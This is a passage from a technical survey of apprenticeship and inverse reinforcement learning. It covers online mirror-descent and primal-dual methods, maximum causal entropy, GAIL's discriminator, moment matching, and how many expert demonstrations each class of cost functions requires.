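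Here η and η′ are step sizes. The policy shifts probability towards actions with low expected future cost, and the cost rises wherever the learner goes more often than the expert. Neither update requires computing an optimal policy.

The argument that this works uses regret, the amount by which a player's total over all episodes falls short of what its best fixed choice would have achieved. Write R_π and R_c for the two players' regrets. Then, if the expert's occupancy measure is known exactly,

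max over c of Σ [J(πₖ, c) − J(π_E, c)]

≤ Σ [J(πₖ, cₖ) − J(π_E, cₖ)] + R_c

≤ R_π + R_c.

The second line holds because the cost player's changing costs did almost as well as any fixed cost. The third holds because the learner did almost as well as any fixed policy, including the expert's. Mirror descent keeps both regrets on the order of √K over K episodes, so the average gap shrinks to zero as K grows.

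The learner doesn't know the transition probabilities and has only N expert trajectories. Taking both into account, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound for S states and A actions is

√(H⁴S²AK) + √(H³SAK²/N).

Dividing by K gives the average excess per episode, √(H⁴S²A/K) + √(H³SA/N). More practice shrinks only the first term, so with few recordings, uncertainty about the expert's behavior remains however long the learner trains.

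The learner cannot beat the expert over the class of costs between 0 and 1, even though these costs are never negative. Every episode has H steps, so subtracting 1/2 from each cost lowers every policy's total by H/2 and leaves the differences between policies unchanged. The class is therefore equivalent to the costs between −1/2 and 1/2, which are symmetric about zero, so the smallest possible gap between the learner and the expert is zero.

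To learn the transitions, the algorithm explores by lowering the estimated cost of actions it has rarely tried. A learner that only has to follow an expert can still benefit from exploring, because with few demonstrations it can't accurately predict the consequences of actions even in states the expert visits. In a small test problem, with results averaged over 400 runs, exploration consistently reduced regret, even when the learner started from transition estimates based on the expert's data. Starting from a cloned policy also helped, and with plentiful demonstrations cloning alone was enough.

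Shani and colleagues also built a version with neural-network policies and tested it on simulated robots with 10 expert trajectories per task. They tried both linear and neural-network costs, and compared each with Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), whose cost function is also a neural network. They describe the results as comparable to GAIL in their introduction, but report in their results section that both versions outperformed it. The linear costs did almost as well as the neural ones, which is more surprising because critics of apprenticeship learning had blamed linear classes for its limits. Matching the expert under a linear class of costs can be enough for a robot to learn to walk, even if the class doesn't contain the true cost.

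### Replacing the flow constraints with prices

The bound for online learning grows with the number of states, and LPAL's program does as well. Kamoutsi and colleagues avoid this by turning the flow constraints into prices. If I(s) is the imbalance in state s, meaning arrivals and starts minus visits, they solve

min over ρ of max over w and u of w · (μ(ρ) − μ_E) + Σₛ u(s) I(s),

where μ(ρ) is the vector of feature expectations that ρ gives. The opponent now chooses the cost weights w and a price u(s) for each state, and an occupancy measure that breaks the flow constraints incurs a charge. At the solution, the prices equal the optimal value function for the learned weights.

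To remove the dependence on the number of states, the method represents both ρ and u as weighted sums of a limited number of chosen functions. Each round makes three calls to a simulator that can start from any state-action pair, then updates the weights for ρ, u and the cost function with a mirror-descent step. The number of rounds needed grows with 1/ε² and, for small ε, in proportion to the number of functions used for ρ, but it does not depend on the number of states or actions.

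This approach leaves an error that more computation can't remove. On a scale where each policy's cost lies between −1 and 1, the error bound contains the term 2β/(1 − γ) times the l1 distance from the best occupancy measure to the nearest one the designer's functions can express, where β, at least 2, limits the size of the dual variables. With γ = 0.99 and β = 2, the factor is 400. If the functions misplace half a percent of the learner's time, an l1 distance of 0.01, the bound allows an error of 4, even though the costs of two policies can't differ by more than 2. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the designer already has very good functions.

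One suggestion is to use the occupancy measures of existing policies, such as simple heuristics or cheaper, less skilled experts. Every weighted average of these measures satisfies the flow constraints exactly, so the multipliers on those constraints are unnecessary. The problem then reduces to Syed and Schapire's matrix game, with a short list of policies in place of all A^S deterministic policies.

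For the l∞ class, the companion method in *Stochastic convex optimization* adds a fixed penalty for violating the constraints instead of having an opponent set the weight on each constraint. It also requires the transition probabilities, whereas the primal-dual method needs only samples.

### Starting from a guess at the cost

A designer who can't list good basis costs may still have a rough idea of the whole cost function. The inverse-optimisation method of Junca and Leiva, whose objective appeared in the previous section, starts from such a guess, ĉ. Written as a game over all costs between −1 and 1, and up to a change of sign, that objective is

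min over π of max over c of [ J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) − α‖c − ĉ‖² ].

The opponent may choose any cost in the class but incurs a penalty, weighted by α, for moving away from the guess ĉ. When α is zero, the objective is the ordinary worst-case gap over all bounded costs, and as α grows, the problem approaches ordinary reinforcement learning with cost ĉ.

For a fixed policy, the opponent's best choice at each state-action pair is

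c = ĉ + (ρ_π − ρ_E)/(2α), cut off at −1 and 1,

with both occupancy measures scaled to sum to 1. Suppose the learner takes an action in some state one percentage point more often than the expert. With α = 0.1, the cost there rises by only 0.05 above the guess. With α = 0.001 it rises all the way to 1. Even small values of α therefore let the guess dominate wherever the learner and the expert differ little, and in a large environment that is nearly everywhere.

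The objective also limits the damage a bad guess can do. Copying the expert gives a value of at most zero, so the optimal value is at most zero too, and it follows that

J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) ≤ α‖c − ĉ‖² for the true cost c.

If the guess misses 10 obstacles that each cost 1 under all four actions, the squared distance is 40. With α = 0.005, the learner's cost then exceeds the expert's by at most 0.2.

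Junca and Leiva solve the problem by mirror descent, using samples from a simulator and from the expert's occupancy measure. For S states and A actions, the guess adds a term α²S³A²/ε² to the theoretical bound on the number of iterations. This term disappears when α is zero.

In their gridworld, obstacles have a cost of 1, goals have a cost of −1, and wind disturbs 20 percent of moves. They made a suboptimal expert by stopping a linear-program solver early, and the guess marked a random half of the obstacles and half of the goals. As α increased, the learned costs came closer to the true map, with more cells near zero and clearer obstacles. When α was too large, the learner neglected obstacles missing from the guess. The policies for α = 0.001 and 0.005 closely resembled the policy learned without a guess, so in this test the guess improved the explanation of the expert's behaviour more than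 it changed the learner's behaviour.

The results for behaviour were stronger on a stock-control problem. The expert overestimated the cost of holding stock and so ordered too little. With an imperfect guess at the prices, the learner recovered the optimal policy except at the five highest stock levels. In another test, the learner beat the same expert for every α tried, but the guess was the true cost, so planning with the guess alone would have been optimal.

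Another experiment compared the class of all bounded costs with a simplex class built from the three real components of the cost, using an optimal expert and no guess. The simplex version settled faster, but the larger class produced policies with lower cost as the number of states grew. This difference must come from stopping both algorithms after 10,000 iterations, not from the simplex class itself, because an exact solution over either class is optimal if the true cost is in the class and the expert is optimal for it.

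The table compares these methods with the two that plan in every round. A "free simulator" is one that can start from any state-action pair.

| Method | Cost class | Cost player | Policy player | Access to the environment | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | l2 | Best response | Solves an MDP and adds the policy to the mixture | Transition probabilities or simulator | Mixed policy |
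| MWAL | Simplex | Multiplicative step | Solves an MDP | Transition probabilities or simulator | Mixed policy |
| LPAL | Simplex | Becomes k constraints | Solves one linear program | Transition probabilities | Single policy |
| IM-REINFORCE, IM-TRPO | l2 or simplex | Best response | Gradient or trust-region step | Trial runs | Single policy, locally optimal |
| Online apprenticeship learning | Costs from 0 to 1; linear or neural in the large-scale version | Mirror-descent step | Mirror-descent step | Trial runs | Sequence of policies with low regret |
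| Primal-dual | Simplex | Mirror-descent step on weights and prices | Mirror-descent step on occupancy measure | Free simulator | Single policy |
| Inverse optimisation with a guess | Costs from −1 to 1, with a penalty for leaving the guess | Mirror-descent step on costs and prices | Mirror-descent step on occupancy measure | Free simulator | Single policy and a cost function |

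## Entropy, penalties and neural-network cost functions

Many policies can have the same feature expectations, and the algorithms described so far have no rule for choosing among them. Suppose we add a fourth policy, D = (4, 3), to the three-policy example and treat the four as actions in a one-step task. D has exactly the expert's feature expectations, so a learner can match the expert by always playing D, by playing the earlier mixture of 2/15 A, 7/15 B and 6/15 C, or by playing any blend of the two. No class of linear cost functions can distinguish these learners, because every linear cost function gives them the same cost.

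In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed choosing the most random of the trajectory distributions that match the expert's feature expectations. They argued that any other choice would express a preference that the demonstrations don't support.

### The most random match

The entropy of a distribution, −Σ p log p, measures its randomness. Always playing D has an entropy of 0, and the mixture without D has an entropy of 0.99. The most random match plays A, B, C and D with probabilities of about 10, 34, 29 and 27 percent, and its entropy is 1.31, close to the maximum of log 4 ≈ 1.39 for four actions.

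In longer tasks, some of the randomness comes from the environment. The 2008 model gives each trajectory a probability proportional to exp(−cost) times the probability of its transitions. This works well when each action has only one possible outcome, but *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows that it leads to risk-seeking behaviour when outcomes are random. Suppose a safe route costs 3, and a shortcut costs 1 half the time and 100 otherwise. The successful shortcut has weight ½e⁻¹ ≈ 0.18, the failed one practically none, and the safe route e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. The model therefore gives the shortcut a 79 percent probability, and raising the cost of failure to a million would have almost no effect on this.

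Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by counting only the randomness of the policy's own choices:

H(π) = E[ Σₜ −γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

This is the causal entropy. Under it, the shortcut has its true expected cost of 50.5, and the learner almost never takes it. They also proved that the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log loss, a standard measure of prediction error, among all ways of predicting the expert's actions from its feature expectations and the known dynamics.

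### Why the multipliers are cost weights

The learner now has to maximise H(π) subject to μ(π) = μ_E. The standard method for such a problem attaches a multiplier wᵢ to each of the k constraints and forms the Lagrangian

L(π, w) = w · (μ(π) − μ_E) − H(π).

The learner minimises L over policies, and an opponent maximises it over all vectors w. If any feature fails to match, the opponent can make L as large as it likes by increasing that feature's multiplier, so only exact matches have a finite worst case. Letting the opponent move first gives the dual problem, which is to maximise

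G(w) = min over π of [ w · μ(π) − H(π) ] − w · μ_E.

Since w · μ(π) is an expected cost, the multipliers are cost weights. The inner minimisation is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a bonus for randomness. Gleave and Toyer point out that the original problem is not convex in the policy's action probabilities. But it is convex in the occupancy measure, and Ho and Ermon use this to show that the order of the players does not matter.

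For a given w, the best policy satisfies three equations:

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ],

V(s) = −log Σₐ exp(−Q(s, a)),

π(a | s) = exp(V(s) − Q(s, a)).

These equations resemble those of ordinary planning, with a "soft" minimum in place of the minimum over actions. Suppose a driver can turn left onto a single road to the destination, or turn right and then choose between two roads. All three routes cost c, and there is no discounting. Turning left has Q = c, and turning right has Q = −log(2e⁻ᶜ) = c − log 2. The driver is therefore twice as likely to turn right as left, and each route has a probability of 1/3.

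To improve w, we need the gradient of G. The inner policy can be treated as fixed, for the same reason as the worst cost in IM-REINFORCE, so

∇G(w) = μ(π) − μ_E = g.

The gradient g is the feature gap. Each round solves the three equations and then sets w ← w + αg, where α is the step size. This update raises the cost of any feature the learner has more of than the expert. The method adds up the gaps from successive rounds, whereas the projection algorithm uses only the current gap as its weights. Gleave and Toyer show that maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations gives the same update.

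In the four-action example, w = 0 makes the learner choose uniformly, with feature expectations (3.5, 3.25) and a gap of (−0.5, 0.25). The first step therefore rewards near misses and penalises lost time, and the weights settle at about (−0.30, 0.11). The weight on near misses is negative because the expert has more of them than a learner choosing at random, which doesn't show that the expert likes them.

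Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2008 method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On 7,403 held-out trips, the predicted route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the real one on average, compared with 72.4 percent for the fastest route and 77.7 percent for the closest competing model. The improvement over that model is statistically significant but small. The competing model bases the probability of each turn on the best route available after it, so in the three-route example it gives the left-hand route a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each.

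### Tolerating an error penalises the weights

An exact match is sometimes impossible because the policy above gives every action a positive probability. An expert at (3, 2), on the edge between A and B, never plays C or D, so the weights grow without limit. Estimates from a few recordings cause a related problem, because they almost never equal the true expectations. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, studied this problem while mapping bird habitats from small numbers of sightings, and they addressed it by relaxing the match.

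Suppose the learner only needs ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ β. Write the permitted error as a vector u of length at most β, so that the constraint becomes μ(π) − μ_E = u. The Lagrangian is then

w · (μ(π) − μ_E) − w · u − H(π).

The learner picks u as well as π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, −w · u is smallest when u points along w with length β, and it then equals −β‖w‖₂. The dual problem is therefore to maximise

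G(w) − β‖w‖₂.

Allowing a Euclidean error of β when matching feature expectations adds an l2 penalty of strength β on the weights. In the example, the uniform policy's feature expectations are 0.56 from the expert's, so when β is 0.56 or more, the learner follows the uniform policy and every weight is zero.

The same calculation works for other ways of treating the gap g. In the table, the learner minimises the stated price minus its entropy.

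| Price of a feature gap g | Effect on the weights w |
|---|---|
| Infinite unless g = 0 | None |
| Zero up to Euclidean length β, then infinite | Penalty β‖w‖₂ |
| Zero while each \|gᵢ\| ≤ βᵢ, then infinite | Penalty Σ βᵢ\|wᵢ\| |
| ‖g‖₂² / (2α) | Penalty α‖w‖₂² / 2 |
| ‖g‖₂ | Hard limit: ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 |
| Largest signed coordinate of g | Hard limit: w in the simplex |

Dudík and colleagues derive the first four rows for probability distributions, and the derivation also works for policies. The last two are the l2 and simplex classes with an entropy term added. A hard limit on the gap gives a penalty on the weights, and vice versa. Ho and Ermon note that multiplying every cost in a class by a large constant makes the entropy term negligible, which recovers the original apprenticeship learning problem.

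A penalty can also use information that a fixed class of cost functions can't. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds recordings of drivers of unknown skill and penalises weights that give very different rewards to similar trajectories. If the extra recordings cover all possible trajectories evenly and only near-identical trajectories count as similar, the penalty reduces to an ordinary l2 penalty.

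### A penalty that produces a discriminator

All these versions still need someone to choose the k features. Ho and Ermon removed that step by placing a convex penalty ψ(c) on the whole cost function, with one value for every state-action pair. The learner then minimises

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π),

where ψ* is the convex conjugate introduced earlier. If ψ is the indicator function of the l2 ball or the simplex, this is the problem in the last two rows of the table. If ψ is constant, the learner must copy the expert's occupancy measure exactly, which is impractical with few recordings.

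They wanted something between a small linear class and no restriction at all. Their penalty requires the cost to be negative everywhere and then averages

−c(s, a) − log(1 − exp c(s, a))

over the state-action pairs the expert visits. For a single pair this is lowest at c = −log 2 ≈ −0.69. It rises to infinity as the cost approaches zero, and roughly in proportion to −c when the cost is very negative. Because it averages over the demonstrations, the penalty depends on the data, unlike a fixed class.

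The odd formula makes the conjugate simple. Write c = log D, where D(s, a) is a number between 0 and 1. Then

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over c of Σ [ (ρ_π − ρ_E) c + ρ_E c + ρ_E log(1 − eᶜ) ]

= max over D of Σ [ ρ_π log D + ρ_E log(1 − D) ].

The terms with ρ_E c cancel. What remains is the score of a classifier that receives a state-action pair and estimates the probability D that it came from the learner and not the expert. This classifier is the discriminator. The best one is

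D = ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_E).

If the learner visits a pair three times as often as the expert, D is 3/4 and the cost is log 0.75 ≈ −0.29. If it visits a pair a third as often, the cost is log 0.25 ≈ −1.39, so the learner can lower its cost by visiting that pair more often.

Substituting the best D gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, apart from a constant. With both measures scaled to sum to 1 and m as their average, it equals

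Σ ρ_π log(ρ_π / m) + Σ ρ_E log(ρ_E / m).

It is zero when the measures are equal and reaches its maximum, 2 log 2, when they don't overlap.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) represents both the policy and the discriminator D by neural networks. It is named after generative adversarial networks, which similarly train a generator against a discriminator to produce realistic images. Each round of GAIL runs the policy, takes a gradient step to improve the discriminator at distinguishing the learner's data from the expert's, and then takes a trust-region step on the policy with cost log D. GAIL is IM-TRPO with a trained network in place of the formula for the worst weights.

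### What the richer class gains and loses

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and with the linear methods for the l2 and simplex classes on nine simulated control tasks. GAIL and the two linear methods, which learn by practice, were given equal amounts of it. On three classic tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the linear methods mostly came close to the expert. On the harder robot simulations, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance. With a simulated humanoid, GAIL equalled the expert for every amount of data tested, while cloning never passed 60 percent. With a four-legged robot called Ant, both linear methods did worse than a random policy. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target with an arm.

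These are strong results for GAIL, but they don't prove that linear costs are inadequate. In later experiments by Shani and colleagues, linear costs did almost as well as neural ones, so the features and the training method may explain much of the failure on Ant. Ho and Ermon themselves write that linear classes fail unless someone designs the basis functions very carefully.

The class must still be restricted when the cost function is a neural network. In a continuous environment, the learner almost never returns to exactly the states in the recordings. An unrestricted discriminator could therefore separate the learner's data from the expert's perfectly, and the divergence would be 2 log 2 for every policy, good or bad. GAIL can learn from a few recordings because its network treats nearby states alike. The network's architecture and training now determine which differences from the expert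 count, as the l2 ball and the features did before, but nobody can write down the resulting class explicitly.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is lowest at an exact match, so outperforming the expert also doesn't improve the objective. A designer who knows that some behaviour is bad has to add that knowledge separately. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe a version for highway driving, Reward Augmented Imitation Learning, which does this by modifying the learned reward.

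Training is also less stable. The worst weights in the l2 class have an exact formula, but a discriminator only approximates the worst cost and changes along with the policy. According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), small changes in the discriminator's output can produce very large gradients. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) tries to fix this by changing the formula that converts the output into a reward. The discriminator's raw output approximates log(ρ_E/ρ_π), and GAIL's log D is one of many possible functions of that ratio. The method prompts a language model to generate others, aiming for stable training and good final policies.

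### Rewards that only tell the expert from the learner

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano found the same structure in the 2004 algorithm. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, he compares Abbeel and Ng's method with a proposal to train a learner against a classifier that is itself trained to recognise the human expert. The support vector machine in the max-margin algorithm is such a classifier. Abbeel and Ng call its output a reward function, but it only has to separate the expert from the policies found so far, so it need not resemble what the expert cares about. Training the classifier against all of those policies, rather than only the latest, keeps the learner and the classifier from cycling through the same strategies.

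Christiano's example of a failure is a video game in which the expert sometimes collects a star but the learner can't. The classifier may then learn to label any player who collects a star as human, and the learner may chase stars and score badly even though it could have matched the expert's score.

This can also happen when the learner has partial success. Suppose the expert collects one star and scores 1 per game. The learner can either score 1 without a star, or chase stars, collecting half a star on average and scoring 0. If it chases stars in a fraction t of games, its squared distance from the expert is (1 − t/2)² + t², which is smallest at t = 0.4. A learner that matches feature expectations therefore gives up 40 percent of the score. With the simplex class, which assumes that stars and points are both good, t rises to 2/3 and the learner gives up two thirds of the score.

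To fix this, Christiano proposes that the expert change the demonstration. The expert inspects the classifier, stops collecting stars and plays for points in a way the learner can copy. The expert must be available during training, and Christiano expects this approach to be much harder when humans and machines play in very different ways.

Christiano also says that the 2004 method can never do better than the expert and copies "every linearly measurable quirk". That is true of the matching mixture, but a person who picks one policy from the list, such as B in the three-policy example, can still get one that does better than the expert.

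*Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a discriminator with a direct test of success. It trains a language model on tasks where a program, the verifier, can check the answer, and also uses answers written by people. The discriminator is a copy of the language model with a classification layer on top. Its score affects training only when the verifier accepts the answer, so writing like a person can't make up for being wrong. The discriminator also receives only those model answers that the verifier accepts, because otherwise it could tell the model's answers from human ones just by spotting mistakes.

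Most of the other details deal with instability. The discriminator trains alone for 20 steps before the language model starts to change, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and batches of 1,024 examples balanced between human and model answers. It trains on old answers as well as recent ones so that it can still detect earlier tricks. Abbeel and Ng kept their list for the same reason. The discriminator's updates stop whenever its accuracy on the latest batch is above a threshold, which keeps it from getting too far ahead of the model. The verifier acts as a cost whose sign the designer knows, and the game with the discriminator is needed only to choose among correct answers.

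### Matching rewards or matching values

In all the methods above, the opponent picks a cost for single steps, but it could instead pick a value function. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, treat both approaches as moment matching, where a moment is the expected value of some function of states and actions. They consider undiscounted episodes of T steps, with costs between −1 and 1.

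Write Q_π(s, a) for the expected remaining cost of taking action a in state s and then following policy π. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, expresses the learner's excess cost in two ways:

J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) = the sum over the expert's states of [ average of Q_π over the learner's actions − average of Q_π over the expert's ]

= the sum over the learner's states of [ average of Q_E over the learner's actions − average of Q_E over the expert's ],

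where Q_E assumes that the expert takes over after the first action. The first version needs only recordings. The second needs an expert who can say what to do in states the learner has reached. Since nobody knows the true value function, the learner guards against a whole class of them.

The table gives bounds, up to constants, on the learner's excess cost when training leaves an average discrepancy of ε per step, measured after scaling the functions in each class to a fixed size.

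| Class the opponent chooses from | What the learner needs | Bound | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs of single steps | Recordings and practice | εT | Abbeel and Ng, maximum entropy, GAIL |
| Values under the learner's policy | Recordings | εT² | Behavioural cloning |
| Values under the expert's policy | Practice and an expert to question | εHT | DAgger |

The extra factor of T arises because a single-step cost is at most 1 but a value can be as large as T. Swamy and colleagues use an example to show that this factor is unavoidable. In it, one wrong action sends the learner over a cliff for the rest of the episode. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, a learner can take the wrong first action with probability 0.1 and behave perfectly in all the expert's other states, so its average error on the recordings is 0.001 per step. But it loses about 100 whenever it falls, so its expected loss is about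 10, or εT². A learner that matches single-step costs to the same accuracy can lose at most about 0.1, because its practice runs include the time spent at the bottom of the cliff.

H is the most that any single action can change the expert's expected remaining cost, so it measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake. If a driver who drifts out of lane can return within a step or two, H is small and the third bound is close to the first. At the cliff, H is about T and the third bound is as bad as the second.

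The better bound for single-step costs requires more computation. In a task that branches like a tree, with 2 actions at each of 30 steps, the learner has to search over 2³⁰ (about a billion) trajectories. Matching values on a given set of states involves only 60 choices, 2 at each step. A small ε is also hard to reach in practice. At the cliff, an error rate of κ in every state adds about κT² to the total cost whatever the method, so the learner's actions may have to be almost perfect.

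Swamy and colleagues assume that every class is symmetric, so matching the expert is the best possible result. Their taxonomy shows why maximum entropy methods don't need to return a mixture. When the cost player moves slowly and the learner plays a best response, the learner's policy tends to jump around, as MWAL's did between A and B. An entropy bonus smooths the response, so the final policy is itself close to a solution.

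Their method for single-step costs, AdRIL, combines that bonus with a kernel ball as the cost class. The worst cost then has an exact formula, so no discriminator needs training. In their experiments on simulated robots, AdRIL did better than GAIL on every task. A cost class richer than the linear one can therefore avoid the instability of a trained discriminator.

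## How many demonstrations each cost class requires

Most of the guarantees so far compare the learner with the expert's exact feature expectations. In practice the learner has only μ̂_E, an average over m recordings, and the expert's time is often expensive. The cost class determines how accurate this average has to be, and therefore how many recordings the learner needs.

### The general rule

A learner that knows the transition probabilities, or can practise enough, can work out what any policy of its own would cost under any cost function. It needs recordings only to estimate what the expert's policy would cost. Since the true cost is unknown, that estimate has to be accurate for every cost function in the class at once. Write Ĵ(c) for the estimate of the expert's cost under c, and

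Δ = sup over c in C of |Ĵ(c) − J(π_E, c)|

for its largest error. Suppose the learner picks the policy π̂ with the smallest estimated worst-case gap. Then for every c in the class,

J(π̂, c) − J(π_E, c) ≤ [ J(π̂, c) − Ĵ(c) ] + Δ

≤ sup over c′ in C of [ J(π_E, c′) − Ĵ(c′) ] + Δ

≤ 2Δ.

The second line holds because the learner could have picked the expert's own policy, so the estimated gap of π̂ is no larger than the expert's. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves the rule in this form, with an extra term for an entropy bonus.

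For linear costs, Δ is the largest value of |w · (μ̂_E − μ_E)| over the permitted weights w. It equals the largest absolute coordinate of the error μ̂_E − μ_E for the simplex and the l1 ball, the error's Euclidean length for the l2 ball, and the sum of its absolute coordinates for the l∞ ball. Δ does not depend on the number of policies, and it depends on the number of states only if the cost class does.

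When the best policy beats the expert by v* under every cost in the class, the same argument gives a bound of −v* + 2Δ. In the three-policy example, v* is 1 for the simplex class, so the learner does at least as well as the expert even if both coordinates of μ̂_E are off by 0.5. Knowing the signs of the cost weights can therefore reduce the number of demonstrations needed as well as improve the learner's behaviour.

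A symmetric class, which contains −c whenever it contains c, does not reduce the number of demonstrations in this way. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proves that, when the transition probabilities are known, learning to imitate is at least as hard as estimating the expert's cost. If a learner exceeds the expert's cost by at most ε under both c and −c, its own cost under c is within ε of the expert's. The paper shows the same when the expert is optimal for the true cost, because the learner cannot have a lower cost than an optimal expert.

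### Hoeffding's inequality and the factor k

Abbeel and Ng bound the error one feature at a time. If a feature lies between 0 and 1, its discounted total multiplied by 1 − γ also lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of m independent numbers in this range can stray from its mean:

P( (1 − γ) |μ̂_E(i) − μ_E(i)| > τ ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mτ²).

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the k features strays this far is at most 2k exp(−2mτ²). For a Euclidean error of at most ε/2, it is enough that every coordinate is within ε/(2√k), so they set τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k). Making the failure probability at most δ then gives their Theorem 2:

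m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

The other ε/2 is for the algorithm, which stops once its mixture is that close to the estimate.

The corresponding condition of Syed and Schapire has no factor k in front:

m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

If there are no other errors, ε′ can be as large as ε/3. With the simplex class, the error is measured by its largest coordinate, so each feature only has to be accurate to order ε rather than ε/√k.

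For k = 64, ε(1 − γ) = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 7.85, so the l2 bound is about 100,000 trajectories and the simplex bound about 14,000. The difference would be larger if both bounds assumed the same feature range. Syed and Schapire allow feature values from −1 to 1, twice the range assumed in the l2 bound, and doubling the range quadruples the number of trajectories that Hoeffding's inequality requires.

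This looks like an advantage of the game, but Syed and Schapire do not claim it as one. They believe, citing a personal communication from Abbeel, that the smaller bound applies to the projection algorithm too. The reason is that Abbeel and Ng assume true weights in the l1 ball. For such weights,

w · (μ(π) − μ_E) = w · (μ(π) − μ̂_E) + w · (μ̂_E − μ_E)

≤ ‖μ(π) − μ̂_E‖₂ + max |μ̂_E(i) − μ_E(i)|.

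The first term depends on the algorithm and the second on the recordings. Limiting each to ε/2 requires m ≥ 2/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ), or about 1,600 trajectories in the example.

However, the argument for the smaller bound can fail when μ̂_E lies outside the achievable set. Its distance from the set can then be as large as its Euclidean error, so the first term may never reach ε/2. A learner that minimises the largest absolute difference avoids this problem, because the general rule then involves only the largest coordinate.

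All these numbers are worst-case bounds, far above the few trajectories that were enough in the gridworld experiment. Each driving style had only a single recording. With k = 15 and δ = 0.05, the bound in Theorem 2 on the excess cost is then about 14. The costs of any two policies differ by at most 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the driving results.

### When the factor k disappears

The factor k comes partly from treating the features separately. In the gridworld, exactly one of the 64 features is active at a time, so the feature vector always has length 1 and its discounted total has length at most B = 1/(1 − γ). The average of m such totals has an expected squared Euclidean error of at most B²/m, whatever k is.

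*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has a version that holds with high probability. Let v be the sum of the variances of the k feature totals. For weights of length at most 1 and no entropy bonus, the learner's excess cost is at most

2 [ √(2v ln(2/δ)/m) + 4B ln(2/δ)/m ]

with probability at least 1 − δ. Even with v at its maximum of B², an excess of ε = 0.1B requires only about 3,500 trajectories, compared with 100,000 from Theorem 2. If the expert is more consistent, so that √v is a tenth of B, about 400 are enough.

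The table shows how the number of trajectories that suffices grows with k when ε(1 − γ) and δ are fixed. It leaves out logarithms unless the growth is only logarithmic.

| Class | How it measures the error | Each feature between 0 and 1 | One feature active at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex, l1 ball | Largest coordinate | ln k | No growth |
| l2 ball | Euclidean length | k | No growth |
| l∞ ball | Sum of absolute coordinates | k² | k |

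The growth in the third column for the l2 and l∞ balls comes partly from scale. If many features can be active together, one step can cost up to √k under the l2 ball and up to k under the l∞ ball, so a fixed ε becomes stricter as k grows. In the last column, no step costs more than 1 in any of the classes, so scale doesn't explain the growth for the l∞ ball. That growth occurs because the class contains so many different costs that the estimate has to be right about each feature separately.

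### One indicator per state-action pair

With one indicator for every state-action pair, Δ for the l∞ ball is the total absolute error in the expert's occupancy measure. A deterministic expert uses only one action per state, so at most S entries are nonzero, where S is the number of states. The average error is then at most B√(S/m). In the gridworld S is 16,384, and keeping 2Δ below 0.1B on average takes about 6.6 million trajectories.

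For episodes of H steps with costs between 0 and 1, the same calculation gives an excess cost of order H√(S/m), which grows only linearly with H but shrinks slowly as m increases. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compares this with behavioural cloning. In its setting, the expert's policy can differ from step to step, so every step has its own S actions to learn.

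At a given step, the chance that the expert reaches a state missing from all m recordings is of order S/m. A cloned policy may act wrongly there and never recover. The probability that it has gone wrong by step t is therefore up to about St/m, and summing over H steps gives an excess cost of order SH²/m. Without access to the transitions, no learner can improve on this order in the worst case, even if it runs m episodes itself and can ask the expert what to do in each state. In a missing state, it has no information about the expert's action or where its own actions lead.

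Cloning's bound therefore grows faster with H but also shrinks faster with m. Ignoring constants, the two bounds are equal at m = SH², where both allow an excess of 1. With more data, matching the recorded frequencies has the worse guarantee, even though the learner knows the transitions.

This is a weakness of the estimate, and the general rule does not require the learner to use raw frequencies. The 2020 paper introduced MIMIC-MD, which copies the expert in every recorded state and uses the known transitions to calculate where those actions lead. Recorded frequencies are then needed only for the rare episodes that pass through an unrecorded state. By step t these make up about St/m of all episodes, and the error in the expert's state distribution falls from √(S/m) to

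√(S/m) · √(St/m) = S√t/m.

Summing over t gives SH^1.5/m. Rajaraman and colleagues later showed that the method runs in polynomial time. They also equate GAIL's objective with the version that uses raw frequencies, which suggests that GAIL may need more recordings than necessary when a good simulator is available.

They prove that no learner can improve the exponent 1.5 when there are three or more states. In their simplest example, the agent waits in one state and has a 1/m chance at each step of moving to a fork. There the expert chooses a good or a bad state, depending on the time step, and stays in it. For about 37 percent of the time steps, none of the m recordings shows the expert's choice, and knowing the transitions does not reveal it. However, if the expert is optimal for the true cost, a different method reduces the excess in this example to order H/m, up to a logarithmic factor.

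### Cloning with the logarithmic loss

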